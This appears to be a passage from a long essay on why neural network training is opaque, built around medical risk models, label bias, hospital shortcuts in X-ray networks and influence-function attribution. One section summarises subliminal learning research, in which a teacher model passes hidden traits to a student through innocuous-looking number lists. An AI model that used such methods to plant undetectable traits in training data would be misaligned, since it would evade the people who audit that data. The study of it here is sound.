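In a network, small steps and many passes may not stop the order of the records from affecting the final weights. The single weight has one best value, and training moves it towards that value whatever the order. A network usually has many sets of weights that fit the records about equally well. Some of these sets produce identical outputs. For example, the eight intermediate units in the pneumonia network of the 1990s could be arranged in 40,320 ways without changing any output. Other sets give the same outputs for ordinary patients but different outputs for unusual ones. The starting weights and the order of the records help to determine which set the training reaches.

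### Why Søgaard blames order and not size

People often assume that networks are opaque because they are so big. Søgaard tests this by taking a model that people already understand, adding one suspected cause of opacity, and asking whether people can still understand it.

One of his test cases is naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how common each finding is among patients with each outcome. A version with a million such numbers would be too big for anyone to follow, so it would have inference opacity. But each number would still be easy to trace, so size alone does not produce training opacity. For example, a researcher can check the number for asthma among patients who died by counting those patients and then counting how many of them had asthma.

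Søgaard then considers a network with only two weights. An expert could easily see how it turns an input into an output. But thousands of records may have moved each weight, in a random order that nobody saved, and the final values may depend on that order, so the network has training opacity. Learning in steps does not cause this opacity when the order makes no difference. Søgaard's example is ID5R, a program that updates a decision tree one record at a time and ends with the same tree whatever the order.

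Søgaard's central argument shows that dependence on order is enough to make training opaque, but it leaves room for other causes. For example, developers can train a network by calculating the error over all the records before every step, so the order of the records has no effect. The weights still start at random values and go through thousands of adjustments, and no expert could tell by looking at them how the data had produced them.

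For a hospital, this means that making a model smaller helps only with inference opacity. A five-term surrogate is easier to read than a network with 600 weights, but it contains no more information about the earlier patients. Staff can trace where the surrogate's terms came from, which could mislead them. For example, a program produced the surrogate's −0.7 for asthma by fitting it to the network's outputs. That explains the surrogate's number, but not why the network treats asthma as it does.

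### What the network learned and how it learned it

Boge (2022), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, divides the problem slightly differently, separating how a network changes in response to data from what it picks up from the data. He argues that either can be opaque without the other. His evidence is that researchers have studied each without needing the other.

In a 2017 study of how networks learn, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the desired output as training went on. They reported two phases. The layers first gained information about the output and then lost unneeded information about the input. The training data were just dots on a sphere, because the subject matter was irrelevant to the question. (Later work by Saxe and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the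 type of curve used in the network's units.)

Chang and colleagues (2018) studied what a network had learned about a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted simulated data so that one physical quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network became at detecting the particle. The network could no longer detect one version of the particle once the information about mass was gone. For another version, its performance fell to chance only when the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerged. The researchers learned which quantities mattered without following the network's training.

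Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. The first is close to Søgaard's training opacity. The second is harder to match with Søgaard's inference opacity, because it concerns patterns in the data and not just the output for one input. Søgaard calls the two distinctions only loosely related.

When the woman with asthma asks her origin question, she could mean either. She might want to know which pattern the network learned from the earlier patients' records, and the answer would be that patients with asthma died less often. Or she might want to know how training turned that pattern into these particular weights, though very few patients would.

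Boge, drawing on Sullivan's work, thinks that people can often learn about the world from a model without knowing in detail how it was trained. One of his comparisons is Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, in which people with only a mild preference for similar neighbours end up living apart. The lesson is the same whether someone runs the model on a computer or moves counters around a checkerboard. But Boge adds that a network's success leads people to understand what lies behind the data only when someone uses other knowledge to connect the two. Here, that knowledge is that hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

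### Repeating a recorded run

A developer might reply that training is opaque only because people fail to keep records of it. If she has saved the starting weights, the settings and the data in order, she can repeat the training and get the same weights. Søgaard partly agrees. He says that the origin of a network's behaviour is accessible if we have its training history and inaccessible otherwise.

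Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, and processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These differences can grow. Summers and Dinneen found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that changing a single bit in the starting weights could lead to very different final weights. Developers can often fix the order of the calculations, but this usually slows training.

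A developer who repeats the training perfectly may still learn nothing about asthma, because she ends up with the same 600 weights she could not explain before. With three patients and one weight, the training log is itself an explanation, because anyone can follow three steps. The pneumonia network made 20,000 passes through 9,847 records, so it processed a record about 197 million times. If the program adjusted every weight each time, a full log would contain about 118 billion changes.

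Søgaard's estimate of what an explanation would have to summarise is larger still. For a network with n weights and m training steps, he puts it at

m × n²

interactions or more, which here comes to about 71 trillion. So although size does not cause training opacity on his account, it becomes the main obstacle once somebody has kept the log.

The log is still worth keeping because developers can use it to change one thing, such as leaving out certain patients, and retrain with everything else fixed. Unlike repeating the identical run, this can show the effect of that change.

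Søgaard compares asking how a network reached its weights to asking how someone became who they are, and he says answering that would take a complete recording of the person's past. But someone who asks a friend how she became a nurse doesn't want a complete recording. A few facts about her life may explain it well enough, if they would have led her into nursing even if individual days had gone differently.

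### When the data are explanation enough

Jackson and Pettit argue in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992) that a more detailed explanation is not always a better one, even when other things are equal. In one of their examples, someone heats water in a sealed glass container and the glass cracks. A very detailed explanation would identify the molecule that struck the glass at the crucial point. A coarser one would be that the water was boiling. Only the coarser explanation implies that if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass anyway.

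Kim Sterelny argues similarly in *Explanatory pluralism in evolutionary biology* (1996) that high-level explanations can preserve information that lower-level ones lose about what would have happened if events had gone differently. He contrasts explanations that follow the actual sequence of events with "robust process" explanations, which show that many different routes would have led to the same outcome. For example, a historian could explain the start of the First World War by tracing the actual sequence of events from the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. A robust-process explanation would argue that the alliances and war plans of 1914 would probably have led to war even if the assassin had missed.

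If almost every training run on these records would have produced a network that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, the patient doesn't need to know the order of the records or the starting weights. The lower death rate among earlier patients with asthma explains why the network treats asthma as it does.

This can be put more exactly. Let R(D) be the share of all possible training runs on the data D, with different starting weights and orders, in which asthma ends up lowering the score. The data explain the pattern if

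R(D) ≈ 1 and R(D′) ≈ 0

where D′ is the same set of records except that the patients with asthma died more often than similar patients without it. A value of R(D) near 1 means that the random choices made no real difference. A value of R(D′) near 0 means that the patients' outcomes did. If R(D′) were also close to 1, something other than the outcomes would be responsible, perhaps a rule that the developers had built in.

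With small steps and many passes, the single weight ends close to 0.667 from any starting point and in any order, so the outcomes alone explain it. Philosophers call this an equilibrium explanation because it shows that a system would settle in the same state from many starting points. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik defends an account on which such explanations are legitimate and a single event can have more than one explanation. A developer debugging the training program and a patient asking about her asthma may therefore need different explanations of the same weights.

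The asthma pattern was probably robust in the pneumonia records, since several different methods learned it. But this is only indirect evidence of how often a network would learn it, because the methods were not repeated runs of one network.

Recent studies of training suggest that a network's exact weights depend heavily on chance, while much of its general behaviour does not. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues made extremely small changes to networks during training. Changes near the beginning reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but this effect shrank quickly the later the changes were made. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 training runs of small language models, using five model sizes with ten random seeds each. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data. Training generally went very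 similarly across the runs, though there were a few outliers.

Neither study was about patients. Consistency in general performance is weak evidence about a pattern that only a few records support, and a particular hospital could still be using one of the outliers.

A book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin also sets out a mathematical theory of how runs vary. *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, a forum post that summarises it, compares a network's weights to the molecules in a gas. Physicists understand a gas through its temperature, pressure and volume without following each molecule, and the theory similarly describes the range of networks that different random starting weights could produce. It predicts, for example, that performance will vary more from run to run unless developers adjust the step size separately for different layers, and that a network with too many layers for its width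 will behave chaotically.

A commenter on the post objected that the theory doesn't make any single network readable. If the language model GPT-3 named Geneva as the capital of Switzerland, the theory wouldn't help anyone tell from the weights whether the model also stored the right answer. The objection is correct, and it applies to the hospital too, because only one network scored this patient. The theory could help show that most networks trained on the same records would treat asthma as protective. Someone would still have to confirm that this one does by running the query with her asthma entry changed.

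The training data can't explain what the patient is asking about if it varies between training runs on the same data. Suppose 60 out of every 100 runs produce a network that relies on the asthma entry, and the other 40 produce one that relies on the inhaler. The records explain why the patient's network relies on one or the other, but not why it relies on the asthma entry, since all 100 runs had the same records. That explanation has to mention the starting weights or the order in which the network saw the records. D'Amour and colleagues' medical imaging models show that such differences between runs can be real and easy to miss.

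An effect may also have the same direction in every run but vary in size. Suppose asthma always lowers the woman's score, by between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the run, while the rest of her score stays at −3.3. She falls below the cut-off of −3.5 only if asthma lowers her score by more than 0.2. The records would then explain why asthma lowered her score, but not why it did so by enough to make her low risk.

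Chance affects rare patterns the most. If the records included only three pregnant women and all of them lived, the network might learn in some training runs that pregnancy is protective and ignore the pattern in others. A doctor who told the patient "the network learned this from the data" would be right, but she would be leaving out that chance determined whether the network learned it.

### Doctors can't trace their own training either

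Asking where a network's weights came from may seem unfair when nobody asks doctors a similar question. Søgaard imagines a doctor called Mary who has treated many patients with sleep apnea, a condition in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep. By coincidence, all of them had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, also has bushy eyebrows and describes shallow, infrequent breathing at night. Mary diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric noticed that she kept looking at his eyebrows, suspects that they influenced her, and complains to the National Board of Health.

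The Board will find it hard to settle the matter. Mary may sincerely deny the bias, because people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable. She may no longer remember her earlier patients' faces. Her views may also depend on the order in which she met them and on her prior education, neither of which anyone has recorded. With a network, an investigator could print out every calculation behind a diagnosis, and the developers could have kept the whole training history. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than doctors.

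The advantage exists only if the developers kept the history and will let the hospital use it. A hospital that buys a finished network may know less about the network's training than about Mary's, since it can at least find out where she studied and what kinds of patients she has treated.

Mary can also defend a sound diagnosis without remembering how she learned to make it. If Eric asks why interrupted breathing points to sleep apnea, she can refer him to medical research, which supports the diagnosis however she learned to make it. She has no such research to show that eyebrows matter, and her colleagues will tell her so. This is one reason patients seldom need to ask how a doctor learned. The pneumonia network, by contrast, gives only a number. When that number conflicts with medical knowledge, as it does for the woman with asthma, the training records are one of the few places to look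 for the reason.

The comparison with doctors shows that it would be unreasonable to demand the exact path from the training records to the final weights, since no doctor could provide the equivalent. But Søgaard's story explains Mary's bias with a single fact, that every patient she had seen with sleep apnea had bushy eyebrows. The Board could try to check this against photographs or her former patients, even though the order of her experiences is lost. The woman with asthma is asking for the same kind of fact about her network, and her doctor can give it only if somebody knows what happened to the patients with asthma in the training data.

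## What must be known about the training data

To answer the woman with asthma, her doctor needs to know why earlier patients with asthma did so well, which an ordinary description of the training data may leave out. The table separates five levels of knowledge about a network's training. In it, a "label" is the outcome the network learns to predict, such as whether the patient died.

| Level | What someone knows | What they can answer |
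|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the records came from, their dates and which patients they cover | Did the network learn from people like this patient? |
| 2 | What the labels measured and how the patients were treated | Why did the outcomes in the records turn out as they did? |
| 3 | The individual records | Is the pattern really in the data, and how many patients show it? |
| 4 | The starting weights, the order of the records and the settings, including any earlier training on other data | What else went into this network? |
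| 5 | How to train again, with the software, the computers and permission to use the records | How would the network have turned out with other data or another random start? |

Someone can have a higher level without having the lower ones. For example, a developer can hold every record without knowing how the hospitals treated the patients, which a doctor who worked in one of those hospitals may know without having seen any of the records.

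### Survival and accident

At level 1, a doctor would know that the pneumonia network of the 1990s was trained on records of adults in 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, and so never learned from anyone who stayed at home. Someone with the individual records could also confirm that patients with asthma died less often than other patients. But the 46 findings recorded for each patient did not include care after admission, so even a complete copy of the records would not show why.

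This problem is general. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, note that many different arrangements of causes could have produced the same dataset, so researchers generally cannot identify the right one from the data alone. They also need experiments and expert knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

Some invented numbers show what this knowledge adds.

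| | Patients with asthma | Patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 40 of 1,000 died (4%) |
| Ordinary ward | 20 of 100 died (20%) | 1,080 of 9,000 died (12%) |
| All patients | 65 of 1,000 died (6.5%) | 1,120 of 10,000 died (11.2%) |

A network trained on records that omit the type of care can learn only the pattern in the bottom row, where asthma looks protective. Within each kind of ward, however, patients with asthma died more often. Real records would be harder to interpret, because hospitals send their sickest patients to intensive care and the two groups in each row might not be equally ill. Even if the records included the type of care, someone would have to know how doctors decided which patients went to which ward.

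Explaining an accident of a single training run requires different knowledge. In the earlier example, chance decided whether a network relied on the asthma entry or the inhaler, and levels 1 to 3 were the same for every run. Level 4 differs between runs, but a list of 600 random numbers explains nothing by itself, so the developer has to train the network again.

She could keep the original starting weights and retrain the network with the data in several new orders. If it relies on asthma every time, she could keep the original order and try new starting weights. If some of those networks rely on the inhaler, the original starting weights led the first network to rely on asthma instead. A developer who could retrain the network but had lost the original starting weights and order would learn only that chance decided whether it relied on asthma or the inhaler, and roughly the odds of each.

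### A score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses, to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used system at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

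Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software did not use race as an input.

The bias came from the label. The software's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, assuming that people who need more care cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year, so an accurate prediction of costs ranked them below equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments,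 low trust in the health system and doctors' own biases.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's records, changing only the label. The three labels, all reasonable choices, were total cost, the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of conditions. Because nothing else changed, the difference must have come from the label.

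A surrogate alone would not have revealed this. It might have shown that past costs and certain diagnoses raised a patient's score, and a doctor might have found the costs suspicious. But a model trained to predict illness could also rely on past costs, so even a surrogate that matched the software perfectly could be mistaken for an explanation of medical need. Finding the gap required comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. Explaining it required knowing that the label was cost, which the manufacturer could have disclosed in one sentence.

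Doctors' judgement did not make up for the missing knowledge either. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers write that without a system's training data, label and method, outsiders can only guess at the cause of a disparity. Their own study suggests that a little less information can be enough. They retrained on one hospital's records rather than the manufacturer's national data, and they could explain the bias because they knew the label and had comparable records. They could not have used these to trace a particular patient's score back to the manufacturer's original records.

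### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a different problem in networks that read chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept the Indiana images for testing.

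This network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals it was trained on, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, than at the NIH, where 1.2% were. A network that could tell the hospitals apart could do well on the combined images by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score.

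The researchers calculated that using that shortcut alone, by ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, gave an AUC of 0.861. This is possible because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. This shows that the images contained enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. The sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

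| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the same two hospitals, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The uneven training sets may have made the networks worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images and the margins of error are wide.

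A surrogate for images usually takes the form of a heat map or a list of important regions. It might have highlighted the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image, which looked different at different hospitals, and a radiologist would have known that a marker is not a sign of pneumonia. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heat map could therefore have pointed to the lungs while the network was responding to how the hospital had processed the image. No heat map shows why knowing the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia, which is that the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other.

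Anyone who knows which hospital each image came from and how many had each label can easily find that difference. Explaining it requires level 2. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which doctors use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The meaning of the labels also differed between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a program read the radiologists' reports and marked an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

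Sometimes it is necessary to examine the individual records. In a test on images from Mount Sinai, a network distinguished those from the emergency department from those from the inpatient wards without error. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Describing the dataset as "chest X-rays from one hospital" would have been accurate but would have left out these differences.

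Zech and colleagues also mention a case in which a surrogate might do much better. Many NIH images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A network may learn to look for the tube and then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated. The tube is visible in the image, so a heat map that highlighted it could show a radiologist why the network made the mistake. The asthma case is harder because the treatment, intensive care, appears nowhere in the patient's record.

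### Learning a trait from unrelated data

In both of these cases, someone who looked carefully at the right part of the data could recognise the problem, but that may not always be possible. The X-ray networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so a full account of their training data would have to include these photographs as well as the X-rays. Other networks may have been trained earlier on another model's outputs, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that such outputs can pass on traits that no reader would find in them.

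*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats one version of an experiment in which researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may now answer "cat" much more often than before, an effect called subliminal learning.

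The effect is easier to understand with a model that has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Suppose its answer to a question about asthma is a, and its answer to a question about numbers is a + b. Somebody makes a copy, called the teacher, and lowers its a to −1, so its answer to the numbers question is also −1. The student is a second copy of the original. Training it to match the teacher on the numbers question moves both weights equally, until each is −0.5 and they add up to −1. The student's answer about asthma has therefore fallen to −0.5, although nobody trained it on asthma.

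A student with a different internal arrangement might answer the numbers question with b + c, where c is a third weight. The same training would lower b and c and leave its answer about asthma at 0. This is why Cloud and colleagues thought that the teacher and the student had to share starting weights. For a small change to the teacher, the argument can be put in one line. If Δ is the change in the teacher's weights and g is the direction that raises the answer to the training question fastest, one training step takes the student in the teacher's direction by an amount proportional to

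(g · Δ)²

where g · Δ is how far the teacher's change altered that answer. A square is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. A student that starts elsewhere has a different g, and the guarantee disappears.

Later work supports part of this account. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required, because the student needs the same internal structures to turn the odd pattern of numbers back into the trait.

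In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that sharing starting weights and training data order greatly helps a student model pick up a teacher's bias, but is not required. They compared students trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same small language model, 97% of the students ended with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did. Among these students, the preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points in the first case and only 0.8 in the second. In a second method, where the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, models with a shared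 origin had no consistent advantage.

The effect can also depend on the exact conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a student to prefer wolves, which it originally named in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions. The effect vanished when the researchers adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with all the weights adjusted, but in a much smaller model and with different settings, so both results may be right.

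Analysis can sometimes detect the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had appeared. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Someone who compared the counts with those of an unbiased model could have detected a difference, but not that it concerned an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the changes in the student's weights, without access to its training data.

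None of this applies to the pneumonia network of the 1990s, which learned from hospital records and not from another model. The evidence also comes almost entirely from language models and harmless preferences, so it gives no estimate of how often a medical model might acquire a trait this way. But when a model was trained partly on another model's outputs, reading those outputs may not be enough. The hospital also needs to know which model produced them, what that model had learned, and whether the two models share an origin.

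### How much a full history contains

The most complete version of level 4 would be a record of everything that happened during training. Søgaard estimates its size as m × n², where n is the number of weights and m is the number of batches of records, and he describes this figure as the number of updates to the weights.

A count of updates alone is smaller, m × n, because each batch changes each weight once. A network with two weights and three batches has 6 updates, but Søgaard's formula gives 12. The larger figure makes sense as a count of influences, because the change in each weight can depend on the current value of every weight, including its own. For a real network, either total is far too large for a person to read, so the correction doesn't affect his argument.

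Repeating the training run requires far less information than explaining it. A developer who still has the records, the software and the settings may need only one random number to repeat the run, if a computer generated both the starting weights and the order of the records from that number.

Søgaard also suggests that, instead of following every step, researchers could learn to predict the final weights from a small number, d, of dataset characteristics, which would reduce m × n² to d × n. With a million batches, a million weights and 20 characteristics, the total falls from a billion billion to 20 million. Søgaard recognises that this is still too much to read. He adds that researchers could predict some property of the model's behaviour instead of its weights, but might lose a great deal of information.

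For a patient, that loss may not matter. The five X-ray training sets are a small example of this approach, with the pneumonia rates at two hospitals as the characteristic and performance on new patients as the property. For the woman with asthma, the characteristic would be the death rate of earlier patients with asthma relative to everyone else's, and the property would be how far the asthma entry moves the score. A simple relationship between the two would answer her question better than a list of every update. But somebody would have to train many networks on altered versions of the data to establish it, so this shortcut removes the need for a complete log but requires level 5.

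### What a hospital can find out

Most hospitals have much less than this. Answering the questions about training data that Ploug and Holm expect from some patients takes little more than level 1, but even level 1 information is often missing for commercial products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of these summaries, 53.3% did not give the size of the training sample and 95.5% gave no demographic information. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than it published.

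Research datasets have gaps too. Zech and colleagues knew the sex of only 1,122 of the Indiana patients, and nobody had reported how many of the NIH images came from inpatients. The researchers say the lack of detail about the patients was the main limit on explaining what their networks had learned.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation of where the training data came from and how they selected and labelled it. This covers level 1 but only part of level 2, because a labelling procedure does not explain how hospitals treated the patients. The documentation is for regulators, not patients. Hospitals have a separate claim under Article 13, which Ploug and Holm cite. It requires these systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Both duties are among the rules on high-risk systems that the EU has postponed.

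Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required vendors of certified health-record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including which patients the training data covers and which it leaves out. In December 2025 the government proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

The STANDING Together recommendations, a voluntary set of 29 developed with input from more than 350 people from 58 countries, are closer to what the woman's doctor needs. Dataset compilers who follow them describe who is in the health data and what its limitations are, and developers who follow them examine how those limitations could affect different groups of patients. A careful compiler might well mention that some patients had received different care, but only if the compiler had noticed it.

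Documentation can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues used a set of published language models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. They found that the models had not used different random numbers for those weights, and they had to train replacements. These were open models with unusually good records. A hospital that buys a finished network would have no practical way to find such an error.

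For privacy reasons, a developer cannot give a patient other people's medical records. European privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Nobody can repeat the training once the developer has deleted the records, and removing even a few patients' records may change the network that retraining produces.

A company may also claim that its data or methods are trade secrets. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company making such a claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It is unclear whether this would help a patient asking about the training records.

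Much of the information this patient needs is neither private nor commercially valuable. A table of deaths by asthma and type of care, like the invented one above, identifies nobody unless the numbers are very small. A developer could publish it and keep it after deleting the records. But someone has to decide in advance which groups to count. The pneumonia researchers would have counted patients with asthma but would not have known to count those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, because nobody noticed the patterns in those groups until nearly two decades later.

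## Testing which training data produced the prediction

A table of deaths by asthma status and type of care can suggest why a network predicts lower risk for patients with asthma. A developer can test whether the patients in the table lowered this woman's score by removing their records, retraining the network and checking what it then predicts for her.

### Training again without a group of patients

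In a new example with invented numbers, the hospital counts any risk below 10% as low. The developer trains the network ten times on all the records, each time with new random starting weights and the records in a new order. The woman's predicted risk averages 6%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the runs differ) of 1 percentage point. The developer then removes the records of patients with asthma who had intensive care and trains ten more networks. The woman's predicted risk now averages 14%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

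To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the developer can compare it with its standard error:

standard error = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where each s is a standard deviation and each n is a number of runs. This comes to about 0.7 points. The gap is 8 points, more than eleven times as large, so chance in training is not a plausible explanation.

Suppose instead that the averages were 6% and 8%, both with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap. Twenty networks trained on identical records and split into two groups could easily differ this much by chance, so the developer couldn't tell whether removing the patients had made any difference. With 50 runs on each side, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and a real gap of 2 points would start to be distinguishable from chance.

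Even a clear result needs a control, because removing the 900 patients with asthma in intensive care from the earlier invented table leaves the network with less data, and that alone might change her score. The developer should therefore also remove 900 patients at random, several times, and check that her predicted risk stays near 6%.

The result also depends on which patients the developer removes. Without those 900, the table still has 100 patients with asthma, of whom 20 died, so the new networks can learn that asthma is dangerous. If the developer removed all 1,000 patients with asthma, the asthma entry would be zero in every remaining record, assuming that the software codes "no asthma" as zero. Training would then never adjust the weights on that entry. They would keep their random starting values, and the new scores would reveal little about the missing patients.

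The developer could also add the type of care to the records as an input and retrain, if somebody can find out which patients had intensive care. In the invented table, patients with asthma died more often than other patients within each type of ward, so the new network should stop treating asthma as protective. This would test the explanation, although the new network would be useless for deciding whom to admit, because nobody knows what care a patient will receive when she arrives.

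The pneumonia network of the 1990s took about a day to train, and a modern computer could repeat the training many times, so the developer of such a small network has little reason to use anything but this direct test. Large networks take far more computation to train, and measuring the effect of every record would require a new set of runs for each. With 9,847 training records and ten runs for each, that is nearly 100,000 runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this kind of retraining as typically infeasible, which is why researchers look for ways to estimate the result.

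### Estimating the effect with influence functions

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training records contributed to a prediction. One of the best known uses influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method calculates how the model's final weights would shift if one record counted slightly less, then scales up that shift to estimate the effect of removing the record entirely.

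*Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) gives the formula for the effect of extra weight on a record on the error for a test case. Adapted to the removal of a record and to our patient's score, it becomes

effect of removing record z ≈ (1/n) · ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where n is the number of training records. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find ∇s, a list showing how much her score would change for a small change in each weight.
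2. Find ∇ℓ(z), a similar list for the network's error on record z. It shows how strongly that record pushes on each weight.
3. Find H, a table of how the average training error curves as the weights change, and invert it. Where the error curves steeply, the other records hold the weights in place and removing z moves them little. Where it is nearly flat, they can move a long way.
4. Multiply the three together and divide by n.

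Suppose a model has one weight, which is the risk it predicts for every patient, and training sets that weight to the death rate among the training patients. If one of ten patients died, the weight is 0.1. If the error for each patient is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, H and ∇s are both 1, and ∇ℓ for the patient who died is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The formula estimates that removing her record would change the prediction by −0.09. The true change is −0.1, because nobody else died. With 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, the estimate for one death is −0.0009 and the true change is −0.000901. The approximation improves as each record becomes a smaller share of the data.

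The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights and that the error curves upwards in every direction from there. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that modern networks usually break both assumptions. They have many equally good sets of weights, and developers typically stop training before it reaches any of them.

In a logistic regression with separate weights for the asthma and inhaler entries, only the sum of the two weights affects predictions for the patients whose entries always occur together. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so the error is flat in that direction and H has no inverse. The usual fix is to replace H with a related table that contains no downward curvature and add a small number, λ, along its diagonal. This gives every flat direction a slight artificial curve. The formula then gives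 an answer that depends partly on λ.

H is also large. It has 360,000 entries for the pneumonia network's 600 weights, and 100 trillion for a network with 10 million weights. Methods such as EK-FAC approximate H, and researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

### What the estimates measure in a neural network

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested several attribution methods in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021). They scored every training record for each of 200 test cases, then compared the scores between networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the records, or the number of records processed before each adjustment. The scores were very sensitive to all three. According to *Make Every Example Count* (2023), the most influential tenth of the records overlapped between runs by at most about 33%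 for influence functions, compared with 10% by chance, and the rank correlation between runs was below 0.07.

*Make Every Example Count* found that self-influence, a record's effect on the network's prediction for that same record, was more stable. Its rank correlations between runs were 0.73 to 0.94 when measured on the networks' first layers. Self-influence can help a developer find wrongly labelled records, but it can't show which records affected another person's score.

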